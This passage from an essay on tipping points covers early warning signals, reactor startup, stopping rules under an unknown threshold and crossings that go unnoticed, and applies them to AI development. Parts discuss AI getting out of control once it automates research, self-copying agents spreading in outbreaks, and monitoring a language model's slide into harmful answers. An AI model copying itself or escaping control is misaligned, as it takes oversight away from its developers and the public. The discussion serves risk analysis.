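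Fang and colleagues suggest looking for two signals that may help. One is skewness, in which extreme readings increasingly fall on one side. The other is flickering, in which the system jumps back and forth between its two states before settling in the new one. Flickering can warn people only if the early jumps are harmless and reversible.

In rate-induced tipping, the system fails to keep up with a change that it could have survived at a slower pace, like the grazing animals in O'Keeffe and Wieczorek's model. In Fang and colleagues' simple model of the Earth's temperature, the critical rate is about 0.175. The temperature follows its moving resting state when conditions change at a rate of 0.16, but tips at 0.18. The equation for slowing down assumes that the system stays close to its resting state, so there is no reason to expect the warning signals based on it to work when the system has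 fallen behind that state.

Pushing a system quickly can delay the warning even when the system crosses an ordinary tipping point. Lohmann simulated a simple system 10,000 times while pushing it quickly past its tipping point. The variance and autocorrelation across all the runs rose sharply just before the system fell into its other state, long after it had passed the tipping point. The rise was much smaller in single runs, and a real system provides only one run. A late signal can still shorten the detection lag, which is useful if there is time to reverse the pressure, as there is for a while in the lake.

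In chaotic systems, two nearly identical simulations can show the same signals even though only one tips.

### False alarms

A signal may also appear when nothing is about to tip. The shocks to the system may have grown, or a natural cycle in it may be changing in strength. False alarms matter most when tipping is rare. Suppose 10 lakes out of 1,000 are about to tip, and a detector flags nine of them and one in ten of the others. It raises 108 alarms, and 99 of them are false.

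Even if researchers confirm that a signal comes from slowing down, Lohmann argues, they still don't know whether the system will collapse or only rearrange itself a little, because slowing down comes before both. The Greenland ice sheet, for instance, has several stable states in simulations, including ones that lose only the north or only the south. To find out which comes next, researchers need a detailed model of the system, and early warning signals were attractive because they seemed to make such a model unnecessary.

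Neural networks might recognise an approaching tipping point better than two statistics can. Few records of real tipping exist, so researchers train the networks mainly on simulations. Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues (2025), in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, report that such detectors succeed on artificial data but have had little testing on real data. Lohmann similarly notes that, when machine learning is used to predict the climate, observations cover only a few of the ways the climate could behave. A detector trained on the wrong kinds of tipping could fail without anyone noticing because, as *Universal early warning signals of phase transitions in climate systems* points out, nobody can fully check a prediction of tipping until the event has happened.

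AI might also improve the records themselves. Fang and colleagues hope that generative models will combine plentiful rough measurements with scarce precise ones. This could help with many climate questions, but for early warning it risks repeating the problem that Ben Yami and colleagues found with filled gaps. The detector analyzes fluctuations in the record, and in an improved record those would come partly from the generative model.

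### Studying only the systems that tipped

Much of the evidence for early warning comes from the distant past, where the outcome is already known. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes tests on ancient climate shifts that use only the data from before each shift. One test, on sediment from the tropical Pacific, gave an excellent prediction of the end of the Earth's greenhouse climate about 34 million years ago. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* reports that the climate flickered, with extreme events lasting 20 to 80 years, for more than a thousand years before a wet period in Africa ended.

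These apparent successes come from records that the researchers chose because the climate had tipped. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, tested the effect of this kind of selection. They simulated systems under constant conditions, so that no tipping point was approaching, but some tipped anyway by chance. When they looked only at the systems that tipped, the usual warning signals appeared much more often than they should have.

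A system usually needs a run of shocks in the same direction to tip by chance. During such a run, each reading resembles the one before and the readings move far from their average, so the autocorrelation and the variance both rise. The system therefore seems to be losing its stability, even though the run of shocks happened by chance.

A prosecutor commits the fallacy in the title by arguing that, because an innocent person would be unlikely to match the evidence, a person who matches is unlikely to be innocent. Likewise, finding a signal before most collapses doesn't show that most signals come before a collapse. To show that, researchers must also count the systems that gave a signal and survived. The yeast experiment avoids the error because it compares many populations under controlled conditions, whether or not they collapse. Researchers can't do the same for the Atlantic, because they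 have no set of similar oceans to compare it with.

### Starting a nuclear reactor

Engineers have a reliable way of approaching one kind of threshold. A nuclear reactor becomes critical when its reproduction factor, k, reaches 1. Operators loading a new reactor want to reach that point without overshooting it, but they can't be sure beforehand exactly how much fuel it will take.

Reactor operators put a steady source of neutrons next to the fuel. While k is below 1, each source neutron leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons on average, the same sum as for improvements in AI research. Engineers call this number the multiplication, M. The operators plot its inverse, 1/M = 1 − k, which falls to zero at the critical point.

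Suppose 1/M is 0.5 with 10 units of fuel and 0.3 with 20 units. It has fallen by 0.02 per unit, so a straight line through these two points reaches zero after another 15 units, at 35.

The true curve is rarely quite straight, so careful operators commonly add no more than half of the remaining 15 units before measuring again. Adding half takes them to 27.5 units, where the line predicts a reading of 0.15. If the actual reading is 0.10, a new line through the last two points reaches zero at about 31 units. Loading up to 34 units based on the first line would have taken the reactor past the critical point.

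This is critical slowing down in another form. A disturbance in the number of neutrons dies away at a rate proportional to 1 − k, so 1/M measures how quickly the reactor recovers. The operators supply the disturbance themselves and count the resulting neutrons, so they don't have to infer that rate from decades of random fluctuations.

The method works because of three conditions:

- a known mechanism, so that the operators know what happens at k = 1 and roughly how k depends on the fuel;
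- an observable that diverges, meaning a measurable quantity that grows without limit as the threshold approaches;
- the ability to stop, since the operators add fuel in small steps, can wait as long as they like between them, and can shut the reaction down.

For the Atlantic, researchers dispute the mechanism and are unsure which variable is best to monitor, and the pressure will keep rising for as long as people emit greenhouse gases.

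### Looking for the same signals in AI

Park and colleagues propose watching for slower recovery in the skills that people hand over to AI. If people were close to losing a skill for good, they would take longer to recover from a small disturbance, such as a busy month in which they relied on AI more than usual.

The mechanism is a hypothesis, and even if it is right, the warning signal would be weak. In Park and colleagues' equations, delegation falls back after a disturbance at a rate of γ(1 − K), where K is the AI's ability. The rate reaches zero only at K = 1, but in their simulation skill collapses at K* = 0.85, when the rate is still three tenths of what it was at K = 0.5. Random variation causes that early collapse, so it resembles noise-induced tipping more than the slow approach that gives the best warning. In the equations, recovery in skill slows only through its link with delegation,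 which is a reason to track how much people delegate as well as how skilled they are.

Existing data could not show the signal. The international school tests that Park and colleagues use have been run only seven times in two decades. With seven readings, the standard error of an autocorrelation of 0.37 is roughly 0.35, so it would be hard to tell from 0.90 even if nothing else were changing. AI also improves a great deal between rounds of testing.

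A workplace could get better data fairly easily. A hospital that asked its endoscopists to work without AI one day a week would have about 50 readings a year, and the practice might also protect their skills. If the readings got worse, the hospital could change course, at least while some staff could still teach the others. Of the three conditions, the ability to stop is the easiest to meet here.

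Someone could instead look for slowing down during a model's training. Data are plentiful because developers can measure the model's errors at every step, and they can stop the run and return to an earlier saved copy. But the equation describes a system that fluctuates around a resting state, and a model in training is supposed to keep changing. Developers also change the size of the training steps during the run, which by itself changes the fluctuations.

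A more serious difficulty is that the true threshold depends on the attackers and the defences as well as on the model. A model's skill at hacking might improve smoothly until attackers could use it to do irreversible damage. Nothing unusual need happen inside the model at that point, so there would be no reason to expect training to slow down. Evidence that a particular ability was about to emerge could still be valuable, but it would have to come from tests related to that ability rather than from a general slowdown.

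A different kind of tipping comes closer to meeting the reactor's conditions. In *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, Johnson and Huo (2026) study how a language model can switch from good answers to harmful or false ones within a conversation, such as saying that the Earth is round and later that it is flat. They trace this to attention, the calculation by which a model weighs the earlier parts of a text when choosing what comes next. In their account, the model gives whichever answer, good or bad, is more closely aligned with the conversation so far. From this they derive a formula for how many good answers will come before the first bad one, and they suggest using it as a live monitor.

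They tested the formula on six small models, with between 124 million and 410 million weights. It was right in 16 of 18 cases, only three more than always guessing that the model would switch immediately. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which outsiders don't have for most leading models. Still, there is a proposed mechanism and something to measure, and because the tipping is so easy to undo, the user can escape it by ending the conversation. The formula concerns conversations going wrong, which is different from the world passing a point of no return, and it has no bearing on where a dangerous level of ability lies.

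The mathematics of the reactor method applies almost exactly to agents that copy themselves, because copies multiply in the same way as neutrons. Defenders who could count the copies in each outbreak could plot the inverse of that count and see how close it was to zero. The method also applies to AI research that speeds up further research, if people could measure how much progress each improvement eventually led to.

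In practice, the defenders would need to count outbreaks to estimate k. If they waited for real outbreaks, they would have to accept some harm, and they might miss the copies that hide best and so underestimate k. They could instead release agents into a closed network, but its machines and staff would differ from those that determine k in the real world.

They would also need a quantity to plot on the horizontal axis in place of fuel. An operator knows how much fuel each step adds, but nobody knows how much each new model will add to k. Developers also release models in jumps, so k could go from 0.8 with one model to 1.2 with the next, with no reading in between.

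The ability to stop is the condition most likely to fail when it is most needed. One developer can pause its own work, which no one can do with the Atlantic circulation. But several developers are advancing AI capabilities at once, and none of them can take back weights that another has published. A reactor operator who gets a worrying reading can wait before adding more fuel, but if an AI developer waits, a competitor may take the next step.

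Developers may therefore get no warning before they reach a threshold. They would learn only whether each advance had led to disaster, and they might not learn that until long afterward.

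## How far should one advance if only crossing reveals the threshold?

Farmers clear a forest one field at a time. Each field is worth something to them, but at some point the forest's ecosystem will collapse for good, without warning. How much should they clear?

The economists Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel have worked out an answer to problems of this kind. Their paper *Accounting for global warming risks* (1996) considers greenhouse gases, and *Resource Exploitation, Biodiversity Loss and Ecological Events* (2005) applies their reasoning to forests, rivers and other resources that wildlife also needs. They assume that everyone notices a collapse as soon as it happens, so any amount of clearing that a forest has survived is safe, and the threshold must lie further on.

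### A rule for when to stop

Let x be the percentage of the forest cleared so far, and F(x) the prior probability that the threshold lies at or before x. If f(x) is the prior probability per percentage point at x, the hazard rate is

h(x) = f(x)/(1 − F(x))

Clearing a small further stretch dx brings a lasting gain of b dx, where b is the value of one percentage point of land. It also causes a collapse with probability h(x) dx, and a collapse costs L. The stretch is worth clearing if

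b > h(x)L

So the farmers should continue as long as the gain from another step exceeds the hazard rate times the loss. Tsur and Zemel's formula also includes terms for interest and the resource's regrowth, but the comparison is the same.

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Once the farmers have cleared x points of land without a collapse, the hazard rate is 1/(100 − x), which rises as they advance. At 40 points, clearing another 5 carries a risk of 5/60, or 8.3 per cent. At 80, the risk is 5/20, or 25 per cent. If the loss from a collapse would equal the value of 50 points of land, they should stop at 50. If it would equal only 20 points, they should stop at 80, and if it would equal 100 or more, they should never start.

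This rule gives the highest average net gain, but following it can still make the forest collapse. Farmers who start at 0 and plan to stop at 50 have an even chance of causing a collapse on the way, and their average net gain is 12.5 points' worth of land.

If the farmers have already cleared 70 per cent, they should stay there. Clearing more isn't worth the risk, and going back would give up good land without making the forest any safer, because it has already survived everything up to 70. If the last tenth of the forest is too steep to be worth farming, they should also stay where they are at any other level from 50 to 90 per cent. Tsur and Zemel call this range an equilibrium interval. Two groups of farmers with identical beliefs can both be right to stop at different places, because one had cleared more before it started to worry about the threshold. Farmers who stop short of the threshold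 never find out how much more they could have cleared.

How far to advance depends heavily on the prior over where the threshold lies. For a quantity with no natural upper limit, such as the amount of a pollutant in the air, the hazard rate might be constant. If it is 1 per cent per unit, a 5-unit step carries a risk of 4.9 per cent, however far people have already advanced safely. If each unit also brings the same gain, advancing is either worth continuing for ever or not worth starting.

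The hazard rate could also fall, for example as 1/(20 + x). A 5-unit step is then riskier from 40 (7.7 per cent) than from 80 (4.8 per cent), and a rule based only on the next small step can mislead. If the loss is worth 30 units, the first step fails the test because the expected loss per unit advanced is 30/20, which is more than the 1 unit gained. But a plan to go beyond about 28 units has a positive average gain, because the later steps are safer. Someone with this prior therefore has a reason to continue through the riskier early steps.

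Tsur and Zemel contrast this with disasters that strike at random, such as a fire or an outbreak of disease. Clearing more forest may make such a disaster more likely, but surviving at one level for years does not mean that level is safe. The best choice is then a single level instead of an interval, and it is usually more cautious than the level people would choose without this risk. If the risk is the same at every level, it should not affect how much they clear, however severe the disaster would be.

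### Do smaller steps reduce the risk?

If only crossing reveals the threshold, the size of the steps taken toward it makes no difference to the chance of crossing it.

To see why, divide the route from a to z into steps that end at x₁, x₂ and so on up to z. The chance of surviving the first step is (1 − F(x₁))/(1 − F(a)), the chance of surviving the second is (1 − F(x₂))/(1 − F(x₁)), and so on. When these are multiplied together, the top of each fraction cancels the bottom of the next, leaving

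(1 − F(z))/(1 − F(a))

Farmers who go from 40 to 80 in one step have a 20/60 chance of avoiding a collapse, or one in three. If they take eight steps of 5 points, their chance is 55/60 × 50/55 × … × 20/25, which is also one in three because the intermediate terms cancel. The same argument holds for any prior.

They also learn nothing from small steps that would change their plan. Before a collapse, they can learn only that it hasn't happened yet, and they could allow for that when they made the plan.

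Small steps help if one can learn how close the threshold is before crossing it. The operators of a new reactor add fuel in small amounts because they can use the neutron count after each addition to estimate how close the reactor is to criticality.

Small steps also help if people can reverse a crossing soon after making it. If the threshold lies between 40 and 80, farmers who jump straight to 80 overshoot it by 20 points on average, while farmers who take 5-point steps overshoot it by 2.5. When a small overshoot is harmless, as it briefly is in the lake, small steps can prevent a disaster. And if the danger comes from the speed of the change, as it did for O'Keeffe and Wieczorek's grazing animals, going slowly itself reduces the danger.

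### How much warming to risk

Lemoine and Traeger's *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (2012) applies the same reasoning to global warming. It adds a tipping point to DICE, a standard model in which a planner weighs the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. The tipping point is equally likely to lie at any temperature between the level already reached and 4.27°C of warming since 1900.

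They tried two kinds of tipping point. One strengthens the feedbacks that amplify warming, so that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air eventually warms the planet by up to 6°C instead of 3°C. The other makes oceans, soils and plants absorb up to three quarters less carbon dioxide.

A planner who ignores tipping points lets warming peak at 3.3°C. Accounting for the strongest feedback tipping point lowers that peak to 2.8°C, and accounting for the strongest weakening of carbon absorption lowers it to 3.0°C. The optimal carbon tax in 2015 rises from about $10 a tonne of carbon dioxide to $13.50 or $14. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch your step*, likewise report that tipping points lower the optimal peak by up to half a degree.

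This plan still takes a large risk. Under the assumed prior, warming to 2.8°C has about a 58 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, compared with 73 per cent for warming to 3.3°C. The planner accepts these odds because the loss is limited, since crossing leaves a hotter and poorer world where people can still adjust their policies. With a much larger loss, the same calculation would give a much lower peak temperature.

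The best policy here also depends on the prior over the threshold's location. If the highest possible threshold is 3°C, the best peak is just above 2.5°C. As Lemoine and Traeger raise that limit towards 9°C, the best policy approaches the one that ignores tipping altogether. Being vaguer about the threshold surprisingly makes the planner less cautious in this case, because raising the upper limit puts less probability on each degree and moves the average location further away. Someone who is vaguer because the threshold might be closer than they had thought should become more cautious.

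A planner might also distrust the prior. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities ambiguity, and many people dislike it more than a risk with known odds. In theory, a planner who dislikes ambiguity will pay more to reduce a small risk, but when the risk is large and expensive to reduce, may prefer to save the money for life after the threshold.

In the climate model, even an extreme dislike of ambiguity changed the peak temperature by less than 0.2°C and raised the 2015 carbon tax by only 6 per cent. *Ambiguous tipping points* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) also found that it raised the best tax only slightly. The choice of range for the threshold can matter more than how much the planner dislikes ambiguity.

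The climate also has momentum, so nobody can stop exactly at the edge of what has proved safe. Anything with momentum has to start slowing before it reaches the point where it should stop. When Lemoine and Traeger removed the delay between emissions and warming from their model, the best policy held the temperature at its highest safe level for most of a century. With the delay, the temperature peaks only after the amount of carbon dioxide in the air has begun to fall, and warming already on its way can cross a threshold even if that amount has stopped rising.

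### Adding random shocks

A resource can reach a new low without anyone taking more from it, as when a forest burns or a fish stock has a bad year. *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026) adds such shocks to the problem. In its model, a manager draws on a reserve that also fluctuates at random, and the system tips when the reserve falls to some unknown level.

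The manager needs to track the reserve's current level and its lowest level so far. Only a new low risks tipping the reserve or reveals anything about where the tipping point is. Because a shock could cause a new low at any time, it can be best to let the reserve grow and take only the surplus above a certain level. This leaves a buffer, which farmers in a world without shocks don't need.

In other cases, the manager should first take a large amount at once and then build up a buffer. A third possibility, when reserves are plentiful, is to look for the tipping point as fast as possible. Taking everything at once might go far past the tipping point and leave too little for afterwards, while drawing the reserve down quickly but continuously lets the manager stop as soon as it tips. Going slightly faster would always be slightly better, so no best policy exists. Deliberately searching for the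 threshold makes sense only if life beyond it is tolerable and people notice the crossing immediately.

### What waiting is worth

Stopping for a while can be valuable even if people later decide to go on. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, whose redwood forest example illustrated option value earlier, made this argument in 1974, as did the economist Claude Henry. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, presents it using a two-period model.

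Suppose a government can dam a valley now or later. Building now brings a gain of 2 in the first period. In the second period, the dam has a 90 per cent chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 60, because the valley turns out to be the last home of a valuable species. The expected value for the second period is 9 − 6 = 3, so building now is worth 5. Building later without learning anything is worth only 3.

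Now suppose that biologists will finish surveying the valley before the second period. The government can then build only if the valley is empty of rare species, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If B is the second-period gain or loss from the dam, the information is worth

E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0) = 9 − 3 = 6

where E stands for the average. The first term is what the government can expect if it chooses after the survey, and the second is what it can expect if it has to choose before.

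Fisher treats this value of information as equivalent to the value of being able to postpone an investment. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the two. In the example, the survey is worth 6 to a government that has decided to wait, but waiting is worth only 4 more than building now, because waiting gives up the first period's gain of 2.

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has option value only because people learn something in the meantime. The farmers who stop at 50 per cent learn nothing about 51 per cent just by waiting. Waiting would help them if ecologists were studying their soil, or if similar forests elsewhere were collapsing at levels they could record. Likewise, a pause in AI development would have option value only if researchers used it to learn something relevant to the next step.

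### Exploring without catastrophe

Engineers tuning a robot have to try new settings, even though a bad one could wreck the machine. *SafeOpt*, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is designed to find good settings without ever using a dangerous one. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) explains that SafeOpt needs a minimum acceptable level of safety, some safe starting settings, and a limit on how fast safety can change from one setting to the next.

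The engineers measure safety at a setting they already trust. Measurements are noisy, so the algorithm calculates a range of plausible values and uses the lowest. Suppose that value is 0.3 above the minimum, and safety can change by at most 0.1 per unit. Every setting within 0.3/0.1 = 3 units must then be safe. The engineers can try one of those, measure again and extend the safe region from there. *A Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Approach to Safe Controller Design* (2023) gives the general rule that a new setting counts as safe if safety would not drop below the minimum even if it fell as fast as possible on the way there.

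If safety really falls by only 0.04 per unit, the margin after 3 units is 0.18, which allows another 1.8 units. The margin then shrinks to 0.108, which allows 1.08 more. With further steps, the engineers approach a total of 7.5 units, where safety reaches the minimum, without passing it. Small steps work here because the engineers can measure the remaining margin after each one.

But if safety can really fall by 0.2 per unit, the first step of 3 units could end 0.3 below the minimum. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), a review of 18 algorithms for learning safely, lists as an open question how to estimate the limit on the rate of change and the minimum level of safety when nobody knows them in advance. Some popular versions of SafeOpt don't need an explicit limit, but they still depend on a statistical model. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out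 that many common models already assume that, with high probability, safety changes at a limited rate, so an engineer who uses one of these versions is relying on much the same assumption in a less visible form.

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a learner that meets a new situation in each round and either follows an existing policy or abstains. Abstaining always scores 0 and reveals nothing about what would have happened. Following the policy scores at most 1, but in an unfamiliar situation the loss could be enormous. Liaw and Plaut assume that the policy works well in the most familiar situation and that its score changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

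They prove that some caution is necessary, because a learner that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also prove that caution is not always enough. Suppose every situation is very far from anything familiar, and acting there could be either always good or disastrous. No learner can be sure of doing well in both cases, because it can find out which one it is in only by acting, and one action could do as much harm as all the good the learner might ever do.

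Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm defines a trusted region around familiar situations. The learner always abstains outside this region. Within it, the learner acts until the results show that a particular kind of situation is harmful, then abstains in situations of that kind too. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, so increasing the rounds from a thousand to a million only doubles the radius, from about 7 to about 14.

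Over enough rounds, the learner's average score approaches that of someone who knew from the start when to act, but this can be very slow. If we ignore rare situations and some smaller terms, halving this gap takes about 8 times as many rounds when situations differ in one respect, and about 4,000 times as many when they differ in ten.

The guarantee also depends on knowing the limit on the rate of change. And it doesn't cover fully irreversible harm, as Liaw and Plaut acknowledge, because in their model enough rounds can make up for any single loss. The guarantee still holds if the learner makes some bad mistakes inside the trusted region, but for a threshold that people can cross only once, that region would have to be free of such mistakes.

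### Gradual advance or an early stop?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want humanity to stop well before AI becomes dangerous. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares humanity to someone sprinting towards a cliff in the dark and fog. It argues that AI could get out of control once it can automate all AI research, and that this could happen quietly in a laboratory, without smaller accidents to raise the alarm. Because nobody can tell where the edge is, people have to act before they are certain.

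Others prefer to go forward and adapt. Developers such as OpenAI have defended iterative deployment, releasing more capable models step by step so that the company can learn from their use and society can adjust. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

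The result on step size implies that if only crossing the threshold gives information and nobody can reverse a crossing, ten small releases are as dangerous as one large release that ends at the same capability level. Gradual release is therefore safer only when one of the exceptions applies.

Both exceptions plausibly apply to misuse of a model that runs on the developer's own computers. Clumsy early attempts at misuse can show what the model makes possible, and the developer can close accounts or withdraw the model before the harm grows. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer cut off access in this way. If the danger comes from AI research inside the company, releasing models slowly may not help at all, because the staff can use a model for research before anyone outside has seen it.

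The argument from uncertainty about the threshold's location is also incomplete. That uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether to advance, because the threshold could be near or far away. The stopping rule also depends on how likely the next advance is to cross the threshold and how much harm crossing it would do.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the loss is so large that even a small chance of it is too much. If the loss from crossing is a million times the gain from a step, the step is worth taking only when its risk is below one in a million. A safe record would hardly ever justify such confidence. Even under the falling hazard rate of 1/(20 + x), people would have to advance almost a million units safely before the risk fell that low. This is a better argument for stopping early than uncertainty about the threshold's location, but it also depends on the size of the gains. A step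 that helped prevent some other catastrophe could be worth far more than one that slightly improved a product.

A bound like SafeOpt's would help settle the dispute. Those who favour gradual release in effect assume that the next model can be only somewhat more dangerous than the last, so that safe experience with one model justifies a modest step to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares deny this. They point to the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans, and add that engineers can't predict a new model's specific abilities before running it. If they are right, no amount of experience with one model shows that the next is safe.

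Nobody has established such a bound for AI in general. It may hold for some dangers and not others. For example, the ability to help with a familiar kind of fraud might improve gradually, while the ability to automate the last step of a research process might appear suddenly. For dangers without a bound, Liaw and Plaut's results support abstaining, because each new frontier model may be further from familiar experience than any before it.

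Resilience avoids part of this problem because it can help even if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose a society has safely reached 40, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from there to 100. If better defences move the threshold 20 units further out, wherever it is, the next 20 units become free of risk. If they instead reduce the loss caused by crossing it from 50 units' worth to 30, the threshold stays where it was, but under the stopping rule society could advance to 70 instead of 50.

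Further advances can cancel these gains. A society that moves the threshold out by 20 units and then advances 20 units further faces the same odds as before. Defences also have to suit the danger, and preparing for recovery doesn't help if nobody survives. Still, most defences take time to build, so a slower advance can make people safer even if they learn nothing from the steps themselves. Stopping early would give them even more time, though this would help only if they used it to build defences.

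## What if the threshold has already been crossed unnoticed?

The farmers in the stopping problem notice a collapse as soon as they cause it, so they know that every level they have survived is safe. Many real collapses take longer to show. Breaking up a habitat can doom species that take decades or centuries to die out, which biologists call an extinction debt. Milkoreit (2025) reports in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* that warm-water coral reefs have reached their tipping point and will probably die back over the next two decades. The Greenland ice sheet may have passed its threshold in the 1970s or may not have reached it yet.

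*Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) and *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) present economic models of this situation. In both, nothing visible happens when people cross the threshold, but from then on a catastrophe arrives at a constant rate. People see only whether it has arrived. At a rate of 0.1 a year, for example, the catastrophe has roughly a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, and the average wait is ten years.

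The models differ on whether retreating after a crossing can reduce the harm. Liski and Salanié compare their planner to a skater who keeps going further out on thin ice. Once the ice has cracked it will break, but a skater who turns back at once will be closer to the shore when it does. Retreating can't prevent the catastrophe, but it can make it less harmful. In Guillouet and Martimort's model, crossing the threshold permanently raises the rate of catastrophe, and the catastrophe ends all further benefits no matter how far people have retreated.

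### What quiet years show

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that people have just crossed the threshold, and that harm follows a crossing at a rate of 0.1 a year. If they have crossed it, the chance of t quiet years is e^(−0.1t). If they haven't, the years are certain to be quiet. The overall chance of t quiet years is therefore

0.8 + 0.2e^(−0.1t)

and the probability that they have crossed, given that the years were quiet, is

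0.2e^(−0.1t) / (0.8 + 0.2e^(−0.1t))

The probability that the threshold has already been crossed is 18.4 per cent after one quiet year and 8.4 per cent after ten, and it takes 32 years to fall below 1 per cent. Even a quiet period as long as the average delay leaves more than two fifths of the original probability.

Waiting is therefore more useful when a crossing can go unnoticed than when people detect it immediately. Farmers who stop at 50 per cent gradually find out whether that level was safe.

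### Why the speed of past advance matters

People usually pass many possible thresholds on their way to where they are, at different dates. With F and f again describing the prior, let X be the highest level reached so far, T(s) the date at which people passed level s, and α the rate at which harm arrives after a crossing. The probability of no catastrophe by date t is

p(t) = 1 − F(X) + ∫ e^(−α(t − T(s))) f(s) ds, with s running from 0 to X

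The first part, 1 − F(X), is the chance that the threshold is still ahead. The integral covers every level already passed, and multiplies the chance that the threshold was there by the chance that the harm would not have arrived yet. Given that no catastrophe has happened, the probability that people have crossed the threshold is

π(t) = 1 − (1 − F(X))/p(t)

Liski and Salanié call this the legacy of the past.

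Three hypothetical groups of farmers have each cleared 40 points of forest over the past 40 years, and none has seen a collapse. For each group, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 points, and once it is crossed, collapse follows at a rate of 0.1 a year. The first group cleared all 40 points in the first year, so the chance that it has crossed the threshold is only 1.3 per cent. The second cleared one point every year, and its chance is 14 per cent. The third cleared everything in the final year, and its chance is 39 per cent. That is barely below the 40 per cent it would have estimated before starting, because there has been so little time for a collapse to occur.

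These groups share a prior, have lost the same amount of forest and have seen no collapse, yet they should hold very different beliefs. A visitor who knew only how much forest was gone could not tell which belief was right.

Advancing steadily without an accident doesn't reduce the chance of having crossed the threshold either. For the group that clears one point a year, that chance is 10 per cent after 20 years, 14 per cent after 40 and 20 per cent after 60, because each year adds new levels whose harm may not have appeared yet. The absence of accidents is good evidence only about levels that people passed well over one average delay ago. If the harm from AI models takes years to appear, a developer that releases a more capable model every few months is in much the same position as the group that cleared everything in the final year.

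### Going on, waiting or retreating

Someone who may already have crossed the threshold has two things to worry about. Going further could set off a catastrophe that was not yet on its way, or it could worsen one that was. In Liski and Salanié's model, when an advance ends for good at a new high, the gain from one more unit, b, just equals the expected cost of both:

b = α/(α + δ) × [(1 − π)hD + πD′]

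Here h is the hazard rate, D is the harm from a catastrophe, D′ is the harm that each further unit adds, and δ is the discount rate. The fraction in front accounts for the delay. With no delay, the fraction is 1 and π is 0, which leaves Tsur and Zemel's stopping rule, b = hD.

As π rises, people have less reason to fear triggering a catastrophe and more reason to fear making one worse. Whether this makes them more or less cautious depends on how much the harm grows with the stock.

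If the harm is fixed, the possibility that they have already crossed the threshold makes the farmers bolder. The earlier figure of 8.3 per cent for the risk from clearing another 5 points, starting at 40, assumed that the threshold was still ahead. For the farmers who cleared everything in the last year, the chance that it is still ahead is only 61 per cent, so their risk of setting off a new collapse is 5.1 per cent. The risk is 8.2 per cent for those who stopped long ago, so the more reckless group has less reason to stop.

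Liski and Salanié call this fatalism and illustrate it with a pandemic in which too many infections can cause the health system to break down some time later. In their example, a planner who puts a high weight on the economy should stop at an infection level of 50 if sure that no breakdown is on its way, but at 110 if sure that one is.

If the harm grows with the stock, a higher π can justify a retreat. Suppose each cleared point makes a collapse worse by the value of 3 points of land, and the farmers can let land grow wild and clear it again at no cost. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, leaving one point unfarmed for a year loses the value of 0.05 points. The farmers who cleared everything in the last year face a 3.7 per cent chance of a collapse in the coming year, so each point they give up reduces the expected harm by the value of 0.11 points, and they should retreat. The steady group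 faces a 1.3 per cent chance, so each point it gives up would reduce the expected harm by only 0.04 points, and it should keep farming the land it has.

The retreat need not last. After about eleven quiet years, the chance that the hasty farmers have crossed the threshold falls to around 17 per cent, and the land they gave up is worth farming again. They can safely ignore what lies beyond 40 until they are back at 40.

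Liski and Salanié find the same pattern when their pandemic planner puts more weight on lives. With infections at 230, the planner first imposes a complete lockdown, then relaxes it as the feared breakdown does not occur, and eventually lets infections return to 230. A planner who begins with a stronger suspicion that the threshold has already been crossed keeps the lockdown longer but ends at the same level, because the suspicion fades after enough time without a breakdown.

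They suggest that such beliefs might explain why Sweden had looser rules than Finland and Norway early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Sweden's state epidemiologist argued that the virus was essentially impossible to contain, so strict lockdowns would only postpone the inevitable. The model fits this case only loosely, and nobody measured the governments' beliefs. In the version where suspicion makes a planner bolder, the planner never reduces infections from a low starting level, but Finland and Norway tried to do so. In the version with lockdowns, the country that feared the worst should have had the strictest lockdown.

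Policy can also swing back and forth when people can detect a crossing only through noisy measurements. Tankov and De Angelis study this case for a carbon budget of unknown size in *Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction*. They find that the best climate policy alternates between strong and weak as the perceived chance of having crossed rises and falls.

### Caution near the end of the range

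In Guillouet and Martimort's model, the decision-maker cannot retreat and can choose only how fast to advance. Caution means advancing more slowly than someone who ignored the future and picked the speed with the highest immediate benefit. It is worthwhile while the threshold is probably still ahead, because there is something left to protect. The longer no disaster occurs, the more likely it is that the threshold is still ahead, and the stronger the case for caution.

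In one of their examples, the threshold is either at the very start or at 10, catastrophes arrive at a rate of 1 after a crossing, and someone who ignored the future would move at a speed of 2. Someone who knows that the threshold is at 10 begins at a speed of 0.59 and slows to 0.20 just before reaching it. Someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it was at the start begins at 1.85, because caution is probably already useless. If no catastrophe has happened by time 4.9, that probability has fallen to about 6 per cent, and this person is moving more slowly than the one who knows. Both speed up to 2 once they pass 10, because caution can no longer help.

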